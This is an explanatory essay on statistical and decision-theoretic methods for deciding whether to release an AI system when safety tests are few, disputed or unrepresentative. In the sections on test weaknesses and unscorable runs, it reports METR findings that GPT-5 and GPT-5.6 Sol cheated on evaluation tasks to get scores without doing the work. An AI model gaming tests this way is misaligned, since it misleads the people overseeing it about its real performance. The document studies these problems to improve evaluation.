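# Deciding whether to deploy an AI system when safety tests are few or unclear

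## The deployment decision and why its evidence is thin

In a deployment decision, a developer chooses whether to release a trained AI system to users, and on what terms. Developers usually base the decision on tests in which their own staff or outside evaluators give the system tasks similar to those it will face in use and record the results. With thousands of clear results, the decision is mostly arithmetic. It is harder when there are only a few dozen test runs, when reviewers cannot agree on what some of the runs showed, or when the test tasks only loosely resemble the real ones. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") systems often face all three problems at once. Much of the theory for such decisions comes from economics, where decision theorists have long studied how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they don't know the probabilities.

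### The four choices

A developer with a tested system can deploy it, deploy it with limits (such as fewer users or a human check on every risky action), test it more, or hold it, which means not deploying it for now.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, reach nearly the same list from corporate governance. They propose that an organisation act only when its confidence that the action is warranted, given the evidence, exceeds a threshold set in advance, with a higher threshold when mistakes would be more serious. An organisation that falls short can gather more evidence, delay the decision, or add compensating controls. In their account, an organisation that never asks whether its evidence is sufficient tends either to deploy at an unmeasured risk or to pass up unmeasured value. The proposal is sensible, but it leaves open the hard questions of how to measure confidence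 and where to set the threshold.

A simple example makes them concrete. Each job done well is worth 1, and a serious failure costs 50 relative to that, so a failed job leaves the developer at −49. Write p for the serious-failure rate, the unknown probability that the deployed system fails seriously on one job. The expected value of deploying, per job, is then

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (1 − 50) = 1 − 50p.

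Holding is worth 0, so deploying beats holding only if p is below 1/50, or 2%. The system had no serious failures in 50 test runs.

Limiting deployment changes both the value of each job and the loss from a serious failure. Suppose, for illustration, that a human check halves the value of each job and cuts the loss from a serious failure from 50 to 10, without changing p. Limited deployment is then worth 0.5 − 10p per job.

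| Serious-failure rate p | Deploy | Deploy with limits | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2% | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 4% | −1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 6% | −2.00 | −0.10 | 0 |

Full deployment is best below 1.25%, the limited version from there up to 5%, and holding the system back above that. A limited release can therefore be the right choice for a developer who is unsure whether the system is above or below 2%. But if the system is very safe, the limits sacrifice half its value. Many real limits also reduce the harm from a failure by much less than four fifths.

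The table has no entry for further testing because the value of a test depends on what the developer would do with the result. A test that could not change the choice would take time and resources without any benefit.

### Risk and ambiguity

If a developer could prove that p is exactly 1%, some jobs would still go badly, but the developer would know how often, and deploying would be worth 0.5 per job. This would be a decision under risk, meaning that the outcomes are uncertain but their probabilities are known. A developer who has only a record of 50 clean runs doesn't know p, because that record could easily occur if p were 0.1% but could also occur if p were 3%. This uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is called ambiguity.

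A thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 is the classic challenge to the view that the difference doesn't matter because the developer can always settle on a best guess for p and treat it as known. *Precise versus imprecise datasets* (Bricet, 2018) describes the two-urn version. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A player picks an urn and wins a prize if the ball drawn from it has the winning colour. Most people prefer the first urn whether the winning colour is red or black.

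No single probability fits those two choices. Let q be the probability that a player assigns to drawing red from the second urn. If the player prefers the first urn for a bet on red, q is less than 1/2. If the player also prefers it for a bet on black, 1 − q is less than 1/2, so q is more than 1/2. The player's taste for gambling cannot explain this contradiction, because the prize is the same in every bet.

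A developer who holds off deploying after 50 clean runs has not yet shown Ellsberg's pattern, since a developer with a single estimate of 3% would hold off too. Ellsberg's contradiction needs a bet in each direction. Suppose the developer can also take a side bet that costs 1 per job and pays 50 whenever a job ends in serious failure. That bet is worth 50p − 1 per job, which is the value of deploying with the sign reversed. A developer with a single estimate should want to deploy if it is below 2% and to take the side bet if it is above 2%. (At exactly 2%, both are worth nothing.) A developer who firmly prefers to do neither therefore has no single p in mind, and is better described by a set of probabilities, some below 2% and some above.

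A careful person might well stay out of both, but whether that is reasonable depends on the choice of decision rule. Ellsberg's urns show how people behave, which doesn't settle how a developer should behave when other people will bear part of the harm from a failure.

The second urn is also an extreme case, because the player knows nothing about its contents, while a developer with 50 runs knows something. Bricet's own experiment is closer to the developer's situation. She showed participants pairs of bags, each containing 200 red and blue balls, and described one bag by 100 past draws and the other by only 10, with almost the same share of blue in both sets of draws. Participants chose a bag for a bet on blue and a bag for a bet on red. Among the answers that passed a basic consistency check, about two thirds fitted a single probability. Roughly 22% showed aversion to ambiguity by leaning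 towards the bag with more draws, and 11% showed a liking for it by leaning towards the bag with fewer. This was a weaker tilt towards aversion than earlier experiments had found. Even ten draws seem to be enough for most people to act as if they had a probability. However, these were laboratory bets in which nobody doubted the colour of a ball or whether the past draws came from the right bag, whereas a developer can be unsure how to classify the result of a test run and whether the runs represent the system in use.

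### Too few runs, unclear runs, unlike conditions

A clean record of 50 runs can be weak evidence in three ways, which call for different remedies.

The most obvious weakness is that 50 runs is a small sample. If the serious-failure rate is 2%, exactly at the threshold, 50 runs produce one serious failure on average, but about 36% of the time they produce none (0.98^50 ≈ 0.364). Even at 4%, where full deployment loses 1 per job, the developer would see no serious failures about 13% of the time. More runs of the same kind would reduce this weakness.

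They help much less when nobody can say for certain how a run ended. If an ambiguous log file leads reviewers to dispute just one of the 50 runs, the observed frequency could be either 0 or 2%, and 2% is the break-even point. When METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release, an automated review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). An agent that cheats gets the score without doing the job, so a run that the software marks as a success may actually be a failure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the resulting routine, in which software and staff flag suspicious runs and several human reviewers then check and re-score them. The test itself can also be faulty. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection of tasks in January,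 it also dropped 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring code contained errors.

The third weakness, which is harder to measure, is that a system can do well on every test job and still fail in use because the test jobs were the wrong ones. METR acknowledges that its tasks, which are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check, are much "cleaner" than paid work, and it has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. *Against the METR graph*, a hostile critique by Witkin, bases much of its argument on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: automatic scoring, no other agents to deal with, few limits on resources, and very few tasks with penalties for mistakes. The last difference matters most here, because a developer worried about a failure with a loss of 50 learns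 little about it from a task on which mistakes carry almost no penalty.

Test results can depend heavily on conditions, even within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November on how its researchers use coding agents, gives the agents' unaided success rate as 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve its models. An evaluator who had tested only monitoring would have greatly overestimated the agents' success at the other two jobs. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such company data to argue that forecasts built on METR's measurements greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. But he compares two different pools of tasks, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the messiness of real research and how much from the choice of tasks. The software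 used to run the tests can also affect scores. When METR moved its tests from one evaluation platform to another, it found that two of five models, GPT-4o and o3, had scored significantly higher on the old one.

These figures measure how often an agent finishes its work, not how often it fails seriously, and most unfinished work harms nobody. But they show that a success rate depends on the conditions as well as the system, and there is no obvious reason to expect a serious-failure rate to carry over to new conditions any better.

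Srivastava and Sah illustrate the point with two imaginary hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both observe 94% accuracy. One introduced the model through a randomised rollout, logs every case where a doctor overrides it, and watches for drift. The other has only the accuracy figure. They conclude that only the first hospital can defend its decision, and that collecting more outcomes will not close such a gap. That seems right when scoring is unclear or test conditions differ from real use. It is too strong when the only problem is a shortage of runs, since the developer in the example could learn a great deal from another 500 well-scored runs under realistic conditions.

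### Why frontier tests are few

One reason not to simply run the other 500 is that serious failures are rare, and the rarer they are, the more runs it takes to see one. If the system fails once in 1,000 runs, a developer will need 1,000 runs on average to see a single failure. METR publishes the length of task that a model completes 50% or 80% of the time, and explains that a 99% figure would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and would be far more sensitive to broken tasks. The developer in the example needs to know whether the system avoids serious failure 98% of the time, which is nearly as demanding.

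Long tasks are the ones that resemble the work people now give to agents, but they are expensive to build and run, and METR's task suite has few of them. The January 2026 version contains 228 tasks, up from 170. Only 31 of them would take a skilled person 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those 31, relying on estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already passed almost everything in it. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

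Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's time horizon estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks available, which left little evidence of the upper limit of its ability. The scale itself is also uncertain. In a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times widened the confidence intervals by 14%, while counting people's failed attempts raised the estimates by 28% to 47%. The speed of progress from model to model hardly changed, which is reassuring for forecasters but less useful to a developer deciding about one particular model. Tasks also differ in how much information they add.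 Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are of nearly equal difficulty for AI systems. Even a large set of tasks in that range therefore distinguishes strong models much less well than its size suggests.

The suite has since changed. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added some far longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, so the January count no longer covers everything METR uses. The additions ease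 the shortage of long tasks, but some of them bring back the scoring problem. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged the results and found none useful. No program can check such work, and two competent judges may disagree about it.

Time is short as well. METR runs each task six times independently, for about 1,000 runs in all. These could in principle take a day, but the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and reviewers have to check suspicious runs, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. For a model that is not yet public, METR must first set up access controls and debug unfamiliar software. It does not manage to measure every notable release. Its 2026 list of recent models included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 without results. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a longer,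 11-week METR investigation inside Anthropic, but it was about how much AI speeds up the company's research, and no single release depended on it.

Developers are often in a hurry. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that pressure for speed is reducing scrutiny of release decisions, and that AI-written safety documents can look coherent even when nobody involved properly understands the system. They assume this pressure exists and do not measure it. If they are right, the person who signs off the release may have 50 clean runs and a well-written report, but too little time to find out which runs a reviewer had doubts about.

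## Turning a small sample into a range of failure rates

A developer with 50 clean runs still needs a failure rate p, or a range of rates, to put into the formula 1 − 50p. Four standard methods give values of p from 0 to 5.8% for the same 50 runs. The 2% break-even point is within that range, so whether the system looks fit to release can depend on the method.

### Four answers from the same runs

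The simplest estimate of p is the observed failure frequency, 0/50 = 0. If p were 0, deploying would be worth the full 1 per job. But this method assumes that future jobs will turn out exactly as the test runs did, which is hard to accept for a sample this small, and it would give the same estimate after a single run without failure.

The second method is Bayesian. The developer starts with a prior distribution for p, which describes how plausible each value was before the tests, and revises it with Bayes' rule after seeing the results. A uniform prior treats all values from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After n runs with k serious failures, the mean of the revised distribution is (k + 1)/(n + 2), as if the developer had seen one extra success and one extra failure. For the clean record this is 1/52, or 1.9%. At that rate, deploying is worth 0.04 per job, barely better than holding.

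But the uniform prior is odd, because it implies that, before the first test, the developer expected the system to fail on half its jobs. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on failure rates near 0 and 100%, and its mean after 50 clean runs is 0.5/51, or about 1%. Deploying is then worth 0.51. Statisticians offer both priors as neutral starting points, yet switching from the uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior makes deployment look like a comfortable choice rather than a toss-up.

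The third method needs no prior. A system with serious-failure rate p produces 50 clean runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^50. The developer finds the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. This is the exact one-sided 95% upper bound. If the true rate were above 5.8%, fewer than 5% of such test series would come out clean. People often misread the bound as a 95% probability that p is below 5.8%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-sided version to the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. That version splits the 5% equally between errors in the two directions, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 and the bound for 50 clean runs rises to 7.1%.

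The fourth method, the statistician Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, keeps a whole set of priors instead of choosing one. Each prior in the set has a guess t at the failure rate and treats that guess as worth s imaginary runs. Its estimate after the tests is

(k + s × t)/(n + s).

Walley lets t take any value between 0 and 1. With s = 2 and no failures in 50 tests, the estimated failure rate ranges from 0/52 to 2/52, or 0 to 3.85%. The uniform prior sets t = 1/2, so its estimate of 1.9% is the midpoint. A developer can use this range as the set of failure probabilities when deciding whether to deploy the system or hold it back.

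| Method | Result after 50 clean runs | Clean runs needed to get below 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | 1 |
| Mean with a uniform prior | 1.9% | 49 |
| Exact one-sided 95% upper bound | 5.8% | 149 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 | 0 to 3.85% | 99 (for the upper value) |

The last column is easy to check. The imprecise Dirichlet model's upper value after n runs is 2/(n + 2), which is exactly 2% at 98 runs and falls below 2% at 99. For the exact bound, 0.98^n first drops below 5% at 149 runs.

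The range from 0 to 3.85% contains *estimates* of p, each an average over a distribution, so p itself could well lie outside it. A system that fails on 5% of jobs would still pass all 50 runs about 8% of the time. The range also depends on s, which the data don't determine. Statisticians also use s = 1, which lowers the upper value to 1/51, or 1.96%, and puts the whole range below the break-even point.

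The four numbers don't all measure the same thing. In the formula 1 − 50p, p is an average failure rate, which the second and fourth methods supply. The third method's 5.8% bound describes how strong the tests are as evidence against a high failure rate. Putting that bound into the formula gives −1.9 per job, but the third method doesn't imply that the developer should expect to lose that much.

All four assume that each run has the same chance of serious failure, that the runs are independent, that reviewers scored them correctly, and that the tests measure the failures that matter in use.

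### Small-sample intervals in practice

Many AI evaluations report a different interval, based on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. The evaluator takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n). With no failures in 50 runs, the square root is zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that the tests proved the system never fails.

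Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates, generated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sample sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. Even at 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. For samples below a few hundred, they recommend either the Wilson interval, an approximate formula that works well in small samples, or a Bayesian interval from a uniform prior. They consider the exact method's intervals needlessly wide. But their main simulation drew success rates evenly between 0 and 1, while safety tests usually deal with failure rates close to 0, where a developer may prefer the exact method's guaranteed coverage to a narrower interval. The choice hardly matters for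 0 failures in 50, because the upper ends of the three two-sided 95% intervals are all between 7.0% and 7.2%.

The choice matters more with ten runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a simulated network in which an AI agent tries to carry out a complete cyberattack, and the worrying outcome is that it succeeds. One set of ten attempts produced 3 completed attacks, and another produced 6.

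| Completions | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval | Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% | 25% to 42% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% | 50% to 67% |

The exact and Wilson intervals overlap for most of their length, even though one set had twice as many completions as the other. If the true completion rate were the same in both sets, a gap at least this large would turn up about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The imprecise Dirichlet model's ranges in the last column are easy to misread. The two ranges don't overlap, but they only bound the average estimates and leave out most of the chance variation in ten attempts.

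Statisticians still disagree about which approach evaluators should adopt. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a software tool called evalstats for small AI evaluations, uses methods that need no prior. But it describes Bayesian methods as more principled for small samples and closer to how people read intervals, and leaves a Bayesian version for future work. A more basic problem than the choice of interval is that many evaluations report no estimate of variability. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of bias in hiring tools and found that 75% of the results lacked one.

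### Adding what the developer knew before the tests

A developer usually knows something about a system before formal tests begin, but rarely enough to say exactly how plausible every value of p is. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that an assessor who writes down a complete prior anyway adds unsupported assumptions, and that the conclusion depends heavily on them when there are few or no failures. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference, which Lorenzo Strigini and other reliability researchers developed for equipment such as nuclear protection systems. The assessor states only partial knowledge, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, so the method finds the one that least supports the claim at issue, and the assessor reports the result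 for that worst case.

Suppose that before testing, the developer in the example has confidence θ that p is at most 0.5%, and now wants to claim that p is at most 2%. The worst prior puts weight θ exactly at 0.5% and all the remaining weight just above 2%. That is where doubt does the most damage, because the claim is false there but clean runs are still fairly likely. After n clean runs, the developer's confidence in the claim is at least

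θ × 0.995^n / (θ × 0.995^n + (1 − θ) × 0.98^n).

| Confidence before testing that p ≤ 0.5% | Confidence after 50 clean runs that p ≤ 2% | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 339 |
| 50% | 68% | 194 |
| 80% | 90% | 103 |
| 90% | 95% | 50 |

The exact bound required 149 runs, so the "conservative" method can require more testing or much less. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. A RAND Corporation study had used the classical method to calculate that the cars must drive 275 million miles without a fatality before anyone could claim, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe per mile as human drivers. With the conservative method, an assessor with 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than people needs 69 million miles, and one with 10% prior confidence needs 476 million.

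The result depends heavily on the prior confidence, so if the 90% is unfounded, the 95% in the last row is too. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior confidence could come from a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify separately. It is hard to find anything as simple and checkable inside a frontier language model. A developer might instead use the record of earlier models, but that raises problems of its own.

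The worst prior depends on the question. In the example, the value of deploying depends on the *average* failure rate, and the prior that is worst for the average has the rest of its weight at a different failure rate. Suppose the developer starts out 50% confident that p is at most 0.5%. After 50 clean runs, the average is highest if the other half of the prior weight was at about 3%. That average is 1.05%, so deploying is worth at least 0.47 per job. Yet with the same evidence, the developer can be only 68% sure that p is at most 2%. A company rule that demands 95% confidence would therefore block a release whose expected value is clearly positive even under the least favourable prior.

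Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who takes the worst prior for one question and uses it for another will always be too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, likewise describe the method as conservative relative to the claim, the observations and the statistical model. They also note that it amounts to choosing cautiously between accepting and rejecting the software.

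None of these methods can establish a very low failure rate from testing alone. Butler and Finelli made this argument about software on which lives depend in a 1993 paper, as did Littlewood and Strigini in another paper that year. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p clean trials. For a limit of one failure per billion hours, a target often quoted for flight-control software, this means about 3 billion clean hours, or more than 300,000 years on one machine. Prior knowledge helps only down to a certain failure rate. In the example, no number of clean runs would justify confidence that p is below 0.5%, because the developer's prior statement doesn't specify how likely different values of p are below that level.

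A threshold of 2% is far from this range, but it assumes that a serious failure destroys only as much value as 50 good jobs create. If a failure destroyed as much value as a million good jobs create, the break-even rate would be one in a million, and the developer would need about 3 million runs without a serious failure.

### Runs that share a prompt

The count of 50 may itself be misleading. Suppose an evaluator writes 10 prompts and runs each one 50 times. That makes 500 runs, but two runs on the same prompt tend to end alike, because a prompt that confuses the system once will probably confuse it again. Survey statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if runs on the same prompt are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always end the same way. With m runs per prompt, the variance of the observed failure rate grows by the "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ.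 Taking ρ = 0.5 for illustration, the factor is

1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5,

and the 500 runs carry about as much information as 500/25.5, or roughly 20, independent ones.

Repeating the prompts more often would not help, because with 10 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of runs can never exceed 10/0.5 = 20. If all 500 runs were clean, a developer who treated them as independent would report an upper bound of 0.6%. Counting them as 20 independent runs raises the bound to about 14%. This correction is rough, since the design effect describes the variance of an average and not the exact chance of a clean record. The original 50 runs could have the same problem. If they came from 10 prompts with 5 runs each, they would count as about 17 independent runs, and the 5.8% bound would become about 16%.

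Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect in real evaluations. One used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing the names and numbers. The score's standard deviation was 2.65 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.24 with 100 problems from 10 templates. The correlation between variants of a template was 0.74. The 95% intervals that ignored this correlation were nearly the same width in both designs, but with 10 templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

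The correlation was much lower in SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real programming problems from 12 software projects. For a typical system, it was only 0.037 between problems from the same project. Qiu estimates that 40 problems from two projects still give about as much information as 26 chosen at random. The amount of information in a sample therefore depends heavily on what its runs have in common.

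If none of the runs failed, the developer can't use them to estimate the correlation ρ, because the results look the same whether ρ is 0 or 0.9. The value has to come from somewhere else. Qiu estimated it from separate pilot data and widened the intervals accordingly, and the widened intervals contained the true average success rate 93% to 98% of the time. But Qiu was measuring how often models solve problems. Serious failures might be more strongly correlated if a few unusual prompts cause nearly all of them.

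Repeated runs on one prompt are still useful. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found harmful answers to prompts that had looked safe after three or fewer tries. It also reports that estimated failure rates rose from near zero and settled only after a moderate number of repeats. A small sample gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but when failures are rare, most testers who run a small sample will see none.

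Repeating the same prompts can also reveal a weakness that the overall failure rate hides. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), a Bayesian analysis of a test on harmful requests gave a 90% probability that there was at least one request the model handled safely less than 2% of the time. An attacker who found such a request would succeed on almost every attempt. An evaluator who wants to estimate the average rate should therefore use the next run on a new prompt, but one who is worried about attackers should also repeat the old prompts many times.

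*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI's statistical framework for clustered data from expensive evaluations with a nested structure, such as runs within tasks within types of task. The framework estimates each group's success rate and the spread between groups together, and pulls the estimates for groups with few runs towards the overall average. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a later study that uses the package, found that methods that ignore the groups gave biased estimates and could produce differences between models that weren't real. On a test of AI agents, the framework's estimate of how much reasoning improves performance was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the estimate from a method that resamples whole groups.

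Developers who use these models must still choose priors. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) object that *HiBayES* uses priors with almost no information and does not explicitly model the mix of jobs that users will bring. They propose a similar nested model with a set of priors instead of one, and weights that match the expected use. But their model assumes that every job starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones. They accept that this assumption fails for agents, whose later steps depend on earlier ones. For software in general, Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can significantly change conservative estimates.

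### Runs that nobody can score

Now suppose reviewers can't agree whether one of the 50 runs ended in a serious failure.

Arad and Gayer (2012), in *Imprecise Data Sets as a Source of Ambiguity*, modeled how people form beliefs from records in which some outcomes are unclear. Their opening example is a medical treatment that worked in 25 past cases and failed in 25, with the results of 20 more lost. The success rate would be 64% (45/70) if all the lost cases were successes and 36% (25/70) if none were. In the model, a person scores each unclear case from 0 to 1 by how far it counts as a success, then averages over all the cases. A neutral person counts each lost case as half a success and arrives at 50%. A cautious person counts it as less than half a success and less than half a failure, so their probabilities for success and failure add up to less than 1, which is a form of ambiguity aversion.

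For a developer who thinks this way, one disputed run in 50 has a large effect. If the developer counts it as half a success, the failure rate is 1% and deploying is worth 0.5 per job. If the developer counts it as a quarter of a success, the rate is 1.5% and deploying is worth 0.25 per job. If the developer counts it as a failure, the rate is 2%, which is the break-even point.

Arad and Gayer tested the model by asking students how much guaranteed money they would take instead of a lottery ticket. The ticket paid 150 shekels (about $40) if a ball drawn from an urn was of the right type. In the first experiment, with 80 students, one group knew what the urn contained and the other saw only eight past draws with the same proportions. The first group valued the ticket at 69.5 shekels on average and the second at 67.4, which was not a significant difference. People who saw eight clear results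 behaved as if they knew the odds, which suggests that unclear records worry people more than short ones do.

In the second experiment, 292 students saw eight past draws, but for some of them the record left out the colour or symbol of a few balls.

| Winning ball | Average value, clear record | Average value, partly unclear record | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 65.3 | 50.9 | 0.01 |
| Yellow | 78.5 | 70.0 | 0.061 |
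| Yellow with O | 63.3 | 52.4 | 0.076 |
| Yellow with X | 69.1 | 48.7 | 0.003 |

The students valued every bet less when the record was unclear, including the opposite bets on white and yellow, though two of the four differences miss the usual 5% level of significance. The results are also evidence against the simpler explanation that people ignore unclear cases. Ignoring the two draws of unknown colour would have raised the share of yellow from 5/8 to 4/6, but the students valued the yellow bet less.

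Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, reached a similar conclusion using hypothetical choices between art collections that included works experts could not authenticate. In a collection with 6 genuine works, 10 that are not genuine and 4 undetermined, a person who counts half of the undetermined works as genuine estimates that 40% are genuine, while one who ignores them estimates 37.5%. Participants did not seem to ignore them. They also avoided collections on which the experts disagreed, which is closer to the situation of a developer whose two reviewers disagree.

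Evaluators shouldn't drop unclear runs without a good reason. A run may be hard to score because something went wrong in it, in which case removing it makes the system look safer than it is.

Arad and Gayer acknowledge that beliefs in their model do not depend on the number of cases. A developer can fill this gap by combining the two sources of uncertainty. In the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2, counting the disputed run as clean gives the lower value, 0/52, and counting it as a failure gives the upper value, 3/52. The range widens from 0–3.85% to 0–5.8%. To bring the upper value below 2%, the developer now needs 149 runs in total instead of 99. Settling the dispute would probably take much less effort than getting 50 extra clean runs.

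This effect can be large. In June 2026 METR published time horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some of its tasks. The length of task that the model completes half the time was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. The highest figure is over 20 times the lowest, whereas the ends of the wide confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 differ by a factor of 13. METR did not regard the June figures as robust. More runs of the same kind would have narrowed the uncertainty around each figure, but someone would still have had to decide whether to count a task as completed when the model cheated.

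## Using evidence from earlier models and other tests

A developer rarely has to rely on the new model's own test runs alone. Suppose the model in the example replaces an earlier one that failed seriously in 30 of 1,000 runs, or 3%. If the new model fails at the same rate, deploying it loses 0.5 per job. The 50 clean runs don't rule that out, since a model with a 3% failure rate would still have 50 clean runs about 22% of the time. But developers retrain models partly to remove their faults, so the old runs may be a poor guide to the new model.

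The developer needs a way to give the old runs some weight, but less than the new ones. Economists have studied this problem since the 1990s under the name case-based decision theory.

### Choosing from remembered cases

In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, a person lists every possible state of the world, works out what each option would lead to in each state, and weights the results by each state's probability. Gilboa and Schmeidler argue in *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* that people often cannot write this list. One of their examples is a couple hiring a nanny. A candidate might be negligent, look after the child well but neglect the house, or leave at short notice, and a full state of the world would have to specify how every candidate would perform on every such measure. Most couples instead ask for references to find out how each candidate did in other households,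 and they give more weight to households like their own. A developer has the same difficulty with a general-purpose AI agent, since nobody can list in advance all the ways it might fail in use.

In the theory, a case consists of a problem, the act that someone chose, and the result. The decision maker rates each past problem's similarity to the present one from 0 to 1. Each result gets a utility, which is positive if the result is worth repeating and negative if it is worth avoiding. An act's score is the sum of similarity × utility over all remembered cases in which someone chose it. The sum includes only results that happened, so an act with no history scores zero.

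Under this basic version, an undeployed model would score zero whatever its predecessor had done. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore also allow for similarity between acts, so that a person considering renting an apartment she has never lived in can draw on her experience of another in the same neighbourhood.

Let w be the similarity between a run of the predecessor and a job done by the new model, and give the new model's own runs the full weight of 1. The 50 clean runs then add 50 to the score for deploying. The predecessor's 970 good runs and 30 serious failures come to 970 − 30 × 49 = −500, which counts with weight w. The total score for deploying is

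50 − 500w.

Holding scores 0, so the developer should deploy if w is below 0.1 and hold if it is above.

Because the score is a sum, it favours acts with a long history of acceptable results. An act that gave a utility of 1 on each of ten occasions scores 10, while an act that gave 4 on each of two occasions scores 8. If the decision maker regards any result below 2 as a disappointment and measures utility from 2, the scores become −10 and 4, and the order reverses. The choice of zero point can therefore change the ranking, unlike in the standard theory. In the deployment example, the value of holding is a natural zero.

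Gilboa and Schmeidler also describe an average version, which divides the score by the total similarity of the cases. Both versions always give the same answer on whether to deploy or hold, because the division doesn't change the score's sign, but they can give different answers on which of two models to deploy. The average version also gives an odd result when all the evidence is remote. If the new model had no runs of its own, w would cancel out, and the developer would expect a 3% failure rate whether the similarity was 0.5 or 0.0001.

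The theory is meant to complement the standard one in problems where the states and their probabilities are both hard to specify. A deployment decision is partly such a problem. An ordinary statistical model fits the serious-failure rate p quite well, but ordinary statistics offers no ready way to decide how much weight an earlier model's runs should get in estimating p. Similarity in this theory also covers recall, so a past case that nobody remembers has zero weight, and a company that keeps no log of its earlier incidents is in effect giving them zero weight.

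### A similarity-weighted failure rate

Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, turned the same idea into a formula for probabilities. They imagine a physician who wants to know how likely each outcome of a treatment is for a new patient. If she uses all past patients equally, she ignores differences in age and health. If she uses only those who match the new patient in every respect, she may have hardly anyone left. The formula covers everything between these extremes:

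probability of an outcome = total similarity of the past cases with that outcome / total similarity of all past cases.

For the developer, this gives

p = 30w / (50 + 1,000w).

| Similarity w | The predecessor's 1,000 runs count as | Estimated serious-failure rate | Value of deploying, per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 runs | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 50 runs | 1.5% | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 100 runs | 2.0% | 0 |
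| 0.2 | 200 runs | 2.4% | −0.20 |
| 1 | 1,000 runs | 2.9% | −0.43 |

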